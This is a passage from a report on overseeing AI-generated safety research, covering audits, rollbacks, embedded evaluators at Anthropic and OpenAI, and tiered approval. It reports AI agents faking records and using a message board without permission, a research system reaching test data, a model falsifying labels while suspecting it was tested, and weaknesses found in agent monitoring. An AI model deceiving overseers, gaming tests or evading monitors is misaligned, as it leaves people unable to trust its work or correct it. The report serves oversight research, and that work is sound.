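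Bodkin and colleagues respond to the objection that the test is unfair because nobody fully understands how large AI models work. They reply that staff would not have to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. They also argue that short notice and unexpected follow-up questions would make it difficult for staff to cram. To prevent individuals from becoming scapegoats, the company would have to fix any gap the test reveals, and managers could not punish anyone for a poor performance.

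They reject the suggestion that AI reviewers could replace human understanding, because nobody has proved that AI review is adequate. It is reasonable to require that proof, but only a trial could show how much a 90-minute conversation adds to a good automated check.

Bodkin and colleagues' answers are weakest on money and competition. An auditor who depends on a company for income or access has a reason to be lenient, and competition gives companies a reason to relax the standard. The proposed remedies include rules on independence and outside supervision of the auditors, but the strongest is a law, which does not currently exist, that would require these audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditor.

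Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. In the proposed pilot, two outside auditors would conduct 22 audits over about three months. If a tenth of the work would fail an audit, that number gives a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. The auditors would grade each meeting independently before comparing notes, with a target of 90% agreement. Company staff would spend about 150 hours on the pilot. A failed audit would have no binding consequences.

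If the pilot found no gaps, the staff may have understood their work, or the auditors may have been bad at noticing when staff didn't. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not show which was true. An audit could test this by including a few meetings in which researchers who had not worked on a project posed as its authors, without the auditors' knowledge.

### Undoing a flawed result

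Queen and colleagues report a small but real example of a complete rollback. Their audit agents discovered that the research system had gained access to test data while developing a model, which could have made the model look better than it was. The researchers identified the round of work in which this happened, restored a version saved before it, closed off the access and reran the affected research. They could do this because every step was in one set of records. At an AI company, the flaw might also have spread to a model already in use and to decisions staff made in meetings.

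A second reviewer should confirm each flaw the auditors report before they order anything expensive, such as retraining on which the developer would spend millions of dollars. Suppose the auditors examine 100 results from the invented developer, catch three of the five flawed ones, and wrongly object to 2% of the 95 sound ones. They would raise about five objections, and about two of those would be mistaken.

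The developer can take simple precautions immediately. For the deception method, it could switch the old monitoring check back on, stop using the method in new training runs, and mark the safety assessment as unsupported. These steps would do little harm if the second reviewer decided that the method was sound.

The remedy depends on how the method is flawed. If the method does not make the model more honest but is otherwise harmless, the developer can keep the model and withdraw the claim. If it has taught the model to behave differently during tests, the results of other tests may also be unreliable, and retraining from a clean copy is the safer choice. The auditors should then go through the dependency record item by item, and the developer should have to show that it has corrected each one or explain why no correction is needed.

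Developers have a reason to resist expensive corrections. An audit agreement should therefore specify in advance which findings allow the auditors to order a rollback, how soon the developer must carry it out, and how long the developer must keep earlier copies of its models. Otherwise, the auditors will have to negotiate each correction when the developer has the most to lose from it.

### The investigation at OpenAI

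The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best-documented example of outsiders checking an AI developer's records after something went wrong. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices, where they examined how the agents had behaved. They did not review safety research, but they faced practical problems that auditors of research would also face.

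OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit, but they needed three visits in July and August 2026, six days in total, because the early data were incomplete. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon received about 200 more. They also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission, but most of these arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

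During the second visit, the investigators began tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. This suggested that they had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's analysis later put the share at about 30%. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators discovered that agents had faked some of the records only after receiving this larger set.

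To test whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the source of each. They found the exact action behind 93 and identified a likely agent for another six. Auditors of safety research could use the same test by picking 100 model scores mentioned in staff discussions and seeing how many they can trace to an experiment in the records they received. If they can trace only 30, they should ask for more records before estimating how many results are flawed.

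Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. This is about $300 per transcript, although the total also covered other analysis. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of their errors went unnoticed for some time. An early search for deception missed the faked records. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They concluded that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, but that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

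The investigators also could not run the model behind most of the activity, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for preventing another incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out.

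According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has called for future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also wants experiments that retrain a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. Auditors could use these experiments to check whether a rollback removes the real cause of a problem before the developer pays for a full retraining.

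Agreeing on access beforehand would save time, as Charnock and colleagues argue in their case for embedding evaluators inside companies. An ordinary research audit should also be much smaller than this investigation, since it might cover the records of a single training method. But it would be harder in one respect, because an auditor who picks a result at random wouldn't know, as the investigators did, that something had gone wrong and roughly when.

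### The annual audit in Illinois law

Illinois will soon require outside audits of AI developers, though of a different kind. The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits.

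The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules partly address the worry about lenient auditors, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

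The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are published documents describing how a company manages catastrophic risks. The audit provision doesn't require the auditor to rerun experiments or decide whether a safety result is correct, and it doesn't empower the auditor to order a rollback. But the company must comply with its own framework, so if it promised there to conduct quarterly audits of AI-generated safety research and record what depended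 on each result, the annual auditor would have to check that it had done so.

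## Placing outside reviewers inside the company

An embedded reviewer works in the developer's offices and can read an experiment's results on the day the agents produce them. The developer doesn't have to wait for the reviewer's approval, as it would under prior approval. An auditor would see a result only after the developer had used it, and an Illinois auditor will check a developer's compliance with the law once a year. If something looks wrong, an embedded reviewer can object while a new test still takes only a few hours of computing.

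In the earlier example, a gate caught three of the five flawed results but delayed 100 results at a cost of $1 million each. Embedded reviewers with the same catch rate would notice the same three without causing that $100 million of delay. But the developer would decide what to do about each objection. It will probably accept an objection that takes an afternoon to address, but it has much more reason to resist one that would hold up a release, which is where a flaw can do the most harm.

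Reviewers inside the company can also see things that outside tests miss. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had three days to examine a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

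An embedded team could have looked at how the model behaved during training and in its everyday work at the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise in those settings, often long before release. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

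### From a claim to an escalated finding

A reviewer with access to a whole company needs some way to decide where to start. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from the developer's own safety claims and trying to confirm or disprove them. For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

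- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
- The model has never tried it while working inside the company.
- Someone would notice if the model reasoned about doing it.

The same approach works for a single research result, such as the invented method that seemed to cut deceptive answers from 20% to 5%. The reviewer picks a claim that matters for a coming decision, here that the method makes a model more honest, and writes down what would count against it before looking at the scores. If the model still deceives people when a test looks different from the ones the agents practised on, the method has not made it honest.

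The reviewer then gathers evidence from the company's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three, because each can expose gaps in the others. In this case, the logs show that the agents tried 40 methods, but the write-up includes only one. The researcher who accepted the method admits that nobody compared the training examples with the test questions. The reviewer compares them and finds that they share a format.

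Next, the reviewer runs a new test in which the model works in a simulated shop. The trained model deceives customers in 18% of conversations and the untrained one in 20%. The reviewer tells the research team the same day, which in most cases should be enough for the team to change or drop the method. If the team intends to go ahead anyway, the reviewer writes up the finding, lets the staff correct any factual errors, and takes it to someone more senior. When the team changes the method, the reviewer repeats the test.

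### How long reviewers stay and whom they can tell

The most detailed plan for embedded review comes from a September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They compare three lengths of stay. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but nobody knows how long a review will take until the reviewers understand the systems, and a deadline discourages them from following up surprises. A flexible review ends when the reviewers have answered their questions, but it can run too long if the two sides have not agreed what would count as an answer. After either kind of review ends, nobody from outside is watching until the next one starts.

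Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer reviewers to stay permanently. AI companies change quickly, and a developer might adopt a new model, give its agents more tools or alter its monitoring the week after reviewers leave. Permanent reviewers can examine such changes as they happen and check that fixes keep working. After an incident, they can start investigating without first negotiating access and learning how the systems work.

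This argument is particularly strong for research. The hypothetical developer produces almost three times as many results in its twelfth month as in its first, and a reviewer who left after the first month would see none of the later results.

The main drawbacks are the staff time needed on both sides, greater exposure of company secrets, and the risk that reviewers become too friendly with the people they review. Charnock and colleagues accept that these drawbacks may make embedded review hard to justify where systems change slowly, but they expect few such cases at AI developers.

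Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two at every nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator has a permanent presence in the largest banks. American slaughterhouses may not kill animals for food unless a federal inspector is there. Embedded inspectors can therefore have power over the work if a law gives it to them.

Companies that are not ready for permanent reviewers could begin with visits. If a company chooses the timing, it may invite reviewers when it expects good news. Regular visits avoid this problem, but staff can prepare for a date they know in advance. Surprise visits give a better picture of ordinary conditions, although security and access may be difficult to arrange at short notice.

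Certain events could also trigger a review, such as a large increase in a model's capabilities, a change in what agents are allowed to do, a serious incident or the failure of a safeguard. Reviewers would often depend on the developer to report these events, because many are visible only from inside. As a stopgap, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits of flexible length, with extra visits after trigger events. Permanent reviewers could use the same triggers to decide when to look more closely.

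They want the reviewers to publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope, the findings, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. A summary would not let readers judge the evidence, and a bare statement that a review took place could create a false sense of security. Quarterly reports would also match the default schedule in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Three months is a long time in automated research, so reviewers should tell the developer about a flaw as soon as they find it.

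Charnock and colleagues recommend that one senior employee responsible for safety be formally accountable for responding to findings. Because that person may have reasons to play down bad news or lack the authority to act on it, serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. As a last resort, concerns could go to a government agency, which might have the power to investigate or require changes. Charnock and colleagues consider this difficult to arrange while companies host reviewers voluntarily, because a company that fears being reported to the government can decline to take part. Individual reviewers should also keep their whistleblower rights.

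They don't specify which findings are serious enough to escalate. For research, one workable rule would be to escalate whenever staff plan to use a result that a reviewer considers flawed. The decision also has to come before staff use the result. If a training run starts in ten days and the board's safety committee meets once a month, staff may already be using the method to train the model before the committee hears the objection.

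### The arrangements so far

METR ran the first trial of embedded review in March 2026. It sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to try to defeat part of the company's monitoring of its own agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, at least one of which would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed one problem within a day. This is good evidence that access helps, but the trial covered only part of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic declined to act.

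In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside reviewers with ongoing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could keep it by hiring someone to test finished models.

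Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team such access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto its reports. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

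METR could freely publish the main conclusions about risk from its November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that a great deal is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

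Apollo Research defends this kind of arrangement. An independent group can examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets. The public then relies heavily on the group's independence, because nobody else can check the conclusion.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR will look for misbehaviour by models, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI lets all four publish, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay.

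| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Public account, with more detail in May |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
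| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of monitoring | Independent reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

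The announced terms don't let the reviewers stop an experiment, a training run or a release. Transluce has the strongest formal route, since it can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has the authority to act and will also receive Transluce's complete findings, but the terms don't require it to act on them.

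### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics compare these terms with Altman's September pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the reviewers' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's reviewers, the reviewers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the reviewers can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

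These restrictions matter a lot for reviewing research. The logs may contain every run, but researchers often explain only in conversation why a strange result didn't seem worrying. Without the messages, reviewers also can't trace the scores that staff mention to each other back to the experiments.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense because a casual remark can be wrong, but Apollo may be unable to independently establish a judgement that nobody wrote down.

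OpenAI says it gives each group what its assessment needs, which can include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, described this as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that reviewers can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally.

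Some of these limits have legitimate reasons. Charnock and colleagues note that reviewers on site may overhear secrets unrelated to their work, and that courts can sometimes compel people to hand over information they gathered in an audit. But they recommend managing these risks with measures such as company laptops, logs of what reviewers look at, and restrictions on taking documents away. They would still give reviewers the same access as staff who do similar work, and require the developer to give a specific reason for refusing any relevant request.

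The critics are right that the reviewers do not have employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access it describes is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The programme may well satisfy the Accord.

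OpenAI may still keep the larger promise. It and Transluce plan to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. However, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a complaint from Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, that in OpenAI's view the job extended to only a single part of the training of one model. One of the claims Apollo set out to test was that models never attempted subversion while working inside the company, and it cannot establish this if the scope stays this narrow.

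Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. Apollo can at least tell the public that the access was too narrow, which a stricter confidentiality agreement would have prevented.

### Too few reviewers, too close to their hosts

Apollo's six people have four months to examine four claims, or about six person-months per claim. That is far more than METR's three weeks in March, but still very little compared with what a large developer's agents produce.

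Six embedded reviewers who did nothing but examine research results could review about 21 a month, if each worked 160 hours a month and each review took the 45 hours that Bodkin and colleagues budgeted. That is 5% of the invented developer's output in the first month and 2% in the twelfth. Knowing the company's systems might halve the time each review takes, but that would raise those shares to only 11% and 4%. Real embedded teams also have to test monitoring, investigate incidents and write reports.

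Hiring more people will be difficult because few organisations can do this work, and METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo sees an advantage in outside groups that serve many developers, because they can build expertise in scheming that no single company would need for its products. It adds that this works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has emphasised evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Automated tests that can be rerun on every new model would help a small team, as long as someone keeps checking that they still measure the right thing.

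The reviewers' independence is harder to secure. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

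The objection about authority is correct, because Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and no law requires it to continue. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR said publicly that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and Apollo complained about OpenAI's terms during the pilot. Reviewers who only wanted to please their hosts would probably have done neither. But a reviewer who is willing to complain about redactions may still give a friend's experiment the benefit of the doubt.

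The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should have the final say over what their reports contain, declare and deal with conflicts of interest, and have no major business ties to the developer. Their pay should not depend on what they find. Transluce is accepting computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI but no other payment, and will use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under.

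Goodfire is less clearly an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Other professions reduce these risks by moving reviewers between companies or making them wait before taking a job with one they have examined. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year. Both rules have drawbacks, because new reviewers have to learn the systems and few people are qualified. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded reviewers' colleagues outside the company could periodically check the team's findings, which would require the developer to let them see the evidence. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the evaluator's 26-page report after the March trial, but only some METR staff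 received a copy, which was redacted.

Readers may also assume that reviewers approved whatever they had access to. If six people examine 21 of 400 results and report no problems, a developer could truthfully write in its safety case that outside experts had access to all its research and raised no objections. Readers would learn nothing from this about the 379 results the experts never examined. Similarly, because Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, the absence of bad news about them in its report will mean nothing.

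Reviewers can guard against this by publishing how many results they examined thoroughly, how many they only glanced at and how many there were in total. The agreement should also bar the developer from citing the reviewers in support of a result unless they have examined it and written down their conclusion.

### Whether anyone is reviewing the agents' research

No arrangement announced so far covers AI-generated safety research as a category. Charnock and colleagues recommend reviewing how companies use AI internally, but in a note they exclude models that evaluate other models or design research experiments. They suggest that embedded reviewers test new alignment techniques before the developer relies on them, which would include techniques invented by agents. Reviewers would also ask alignment researchers whether they expect today's techniques to keep working for another three, six or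 twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if not.

Automated safety checks can miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect it in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, even though the model showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer who read only the evaluation results would have had no reason to object.

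Transluce's pilot comes closest to a review that could find such a problem. Transluce's staff will ask how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, a question nobody at the invented developer asked about its honesty tests. If agents helped to write or run OpenAI's tests, Transluce will be reviewing AI-generated research. But the announced terms do not include identifying the agents' contributions or studying how they made their choices, and Transluce will see only the tests that OpenAI selects.

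The other reviewers examine different things. METR's November assessment helps estimate how much research there is to check, but it does not establish whether a particular safety result is correct. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo mainly examine how models behave. They may come across flawed research by AI agents, but looking for it is not part of their assignment.

Adding that job to an existing agreement would not be complicated. The developer would give reviewers a running list of the results staff have accepted from agents, with the full logs and failed attempts, and let them attend the meetings where staff decide whether to rely on a result. The reviewers already have desks, laptops and security clearance. They would need more colleagues, since reviewing even 21 results a month would take six people working full time.

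## Sending only decision-critical results to prior approval

Six embedded reviewers who can examine 21 of 400 results in a month have to choose which 21, and an outside team that can examine 100 also has to choose. A flaw does far more harm in some results than in others, so a scheme can require prior approval only for the most important ones.

Researchers have proposed something similar for AI-generated science in general, though in safety research the timing of a review matters as much as its depth. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, suggests automated checks for routine work, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers are expected to audit samples and publish error rates instead of reading everything.

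### Three levels

| Level | What the developer must do | What happens if reviewers don't respond | Example: the invented deception method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Submit the result and wait for a decision | The developer may not use the result | Citing the method as evidence of honesty when releasing a model's weights |
| Notice | Announce the use and wait three days | The developer may go ahead, but must label the result "unreviewed" | Training the next model with the method, after saving an earlier copy |
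| Use at once | Add the result to a list from which auditors draw samples | The developer has already gone ahead | Trying the method on a small model |

A level applies to one use of a result, so the same method can appear at all three levels. At the notice level, reviewers skim a short summary without repeating the experiments. If something looks wrong, they object in writing, and the result moves up to the approval level. In the earlier example, a change to a training recipe could justify a delay of roughly three days.

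### Four questions for choosing a level

A result should go to prior approval if a decision to train, use or release a model rests on it. To check this, staff can ask what they would do differently if the result turned out to be false. If they would change nothing, they can use the result without waiting for approval. New tests need special care, because many later decisions may rest on their scores even if none does today.

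Is there independent evidence for the same conclusion? A developer may answer that a second AI model checked the work and agreed. How much that agreement is worth depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If each reviewer misses a share m of flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is:

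**m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)**

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of flaws would both miss 16% if their mistakes were unrelated (ρ = 0). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 among the mistakes of three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to pick the better of two answers, and each was right more than 90% of the time. At that correlation, the two reviewers would both miss 29% of flaws, so together they would catch 71% instead of 84%. The paper estimates that the three models provide about as much independent information as 1.4 judges.

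Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their mistakes were unrelated.

Choosing a model from another family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes that read the models' internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

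People's mistakes may overlap less than AI models' mistakes do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older AI models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Judging claims and forecasting events are different tasks from reviewing safety research, so the exact figures may not apply. But a developer should not count an AI reviewer's agreement as independent evidence without measuring the overlap in errors. A new experiment with a different kind of test is better evidence. For the deception method, that could be the simulated shop where the embedded reviewer found that the model still deceived customers.

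The earlier inequality shows how much it matters whether the developer can undo the use of a result. Staff should have to show that they have the means to undo it, such as a saved copy of the earlier model.

How much review a result needs depends partly on whether software or a repeatable experiment can check it. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can test. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) explains that a mechanical check certifies only the thing checked, which may differ from the author's claim, and that no general procedure can decide whether the two match. A mechanical check should therefore lower the level of review only if the decision rests on a narrow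 claim, such as a test score.

A result needs approval if a decision rests on it and the other three answers are all no. If any of those three is yes, notice is usually enough. But when a developer plans to release a model's weights or use the model to build its successor, every result that decision rests on should wait for approval, because the developer could not fully recover if the independent evidence or the mechanical check turned out to be wrong.

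### How US drug regulation sorts changes

The United States already sorts changes to the manufacture of approved drugs in this way. Under 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it sells a drug made with a major change, such as a new sterilisation method. For most moderate changes, it must give 30 days' notice, during which the agency can ask for missing information or require prior approval. If the agency later rejects a moderate change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug made with that change. The company reports minor changes, such as replacing a machine with one of the same design, once a year.

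The comparison with research fails in several ways. A drug company can test a new batch for strength and purity against an approved specification, but nobody has an agreed specification for an honest model. Regulators can also list many kinds of manufacturing change in advance, while AI agents may invent a method that fits no category. And unlike a bad batch of tablets, a flawed model may help to build its successor.

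Under the drug rule, a company may strengthen its quality tests as soon as the agency receives notice. An AI developer should likewise be able to add a safety test or monitor at once, but should need approval before dropping one that a safety decision relies on.

### The first month at the invented developer

The invented developer produces 400 results in its first month, of which 5% are flawed. Its reviewers can examine 100 results and recognise 60% of the flaws in them. Suppose 40 results are decision-critical and need approval. The reviewers could examine all 40 and a random sample of 60 others, or audit 100 results chosen at random from all 400.

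| | Review all 40 critical results, sample 60 others | Audit 100 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Critical results reviewed | 40 | 10 |
| Flawed ones among them (5%) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Critical flaws caught (60%) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| **Critical flaws left in use** | **0.8** | **1.7** |
| Other results reviewed | 60 | 90 |
| Flawed ones among them (5%) | 3 | 4.5 |
| Other flaws caught (60%) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| **All flaws caught** | **3** | **3** |

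These figures are averages, so they include fractions of a flaw. Two of the 40 critical results are flawed. Reviewing all 40 catches 1.2 of those flaws and leaves 0.8. A random audit of 100 results includes only a quarter of the critical ones, so it catches 0.3 and leaves 1.7. Both plans review 100 results and catch three flaws in all, but sorting directs more of the reviews to the results that matter most. It also catches critical flaws before the developer relies on the results, rather than afterwards.

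With sorting, catching a flaw still costs about $33 million at the earlier figure of $1 million of delay per result. But a flaw that could change a release decision is much more likely than an average flaw to cause over $33 million of harm.

The calculation assumes that critical results are as easy to judge as others. They may be harder, because they often concern what an experiment implies about an unreleased model. If reviewers caught only 30% of critical flaws, prior approval would leave 1.4 of them in use and random audits would leave 1.85, so sorting would help only half as much.

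The table also leaves out the time reviewers spend on notices. If 60 results arrived as notices and each took half an hour to skim, the total would be 30 hours, less than one full review.

### How results end up at the wrong level

The developer has to do most of the sorting, because it sees the results first. It also has a reason to grade them as unimportant to avoid delay. Something similar happened at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, whose operator replaced the steam generators under a rule that did not require the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's prior approval. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, one of the new generators leaked about a year after installation, and engineers found premature wear in both of the plant's units. The commission blamed vibration caused by changes to the design.

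A former official told the commission's inspector general that the company should have requested approval first. Inspectors could have questioned the company's choice, but Associated Press' *Inspector faults regulator on nuke plant review* reports that a 2009 inspection missed shortcomings in how the company evaluated the replacement. The plant closed permanently. Prior approval might not have caught the design flaw, but the case shows that inspectors can check a company's grading effectively only if they understand what is being graded.

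Suppose the invented developer grades 10 of its 40 critical results as minor. Reviewers then examine 30 results for prior approval and can sample 70 of the other 370. If the 10 are no worse than the rest, about 1.0 critical flaws stay in use instead of 0.8. But staff may be most reluctant to submit their weakest work. If the 10 include both flawed results, about 1.8 critical flaws stay in use, slightly more than with purely random audits, so sorting helps only if staff are reasonably honest in their grading.

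Auditors should therefore check the grades of randomly chosen lowest-level results. They would only need to trace which decisions relied on each result, which might take an hour instead of the 45 hours budgeted for a full audit. Checking 90 grades would take as long as two full audits and would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 10 wrong ones. When auditors find a wrong grade, they should send the result to prior approval and look for similar mistakes. A developer that repeatedly grades one kind of result too low should lose the right to grade that kind. Embedded reviewers could also take over some of the grading.

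Staff who fear a penalty may instead mark everything as critical. If they send 100 results for prior approval, reviewers will have no time left for random samples. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014) reports that drug regulators also faced more submissions. Applications to change how companies make drugs had risen for several years, and the FDA expanded the list of changes that companies could simply describe in an annual report.

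Reviewers of safety research could also move a type of result down a level after a good record. The record would need to be long because, with the invented developer's figures, reviewers would find nothing wrong in 50 reviews about 22% of the time.

**Splitting a result** is another way to avoid prior approval. A developer could present the deception method as a set of new training examples, a small change to the scoring rule and a data filter, and grade each as minor. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004) recommends that companies submit related changes under the strictest category that applies to any of them. This stops a company from hiding a major change among minor ones, but it doesn't help if every piece looks minor alone. Safety reviewers should therefore apply the four questions to the whole group, which could include all results that inform the same decision or that agents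 developed as parts of one method.

A result can also start out minor and become critical later. An agent might write a rough honesty test for a pilot, where a mistake would waste a few hours. Six months later, staff might use scores from the same test to decide whether to release a model, and its original grade as minor would no longer fit.

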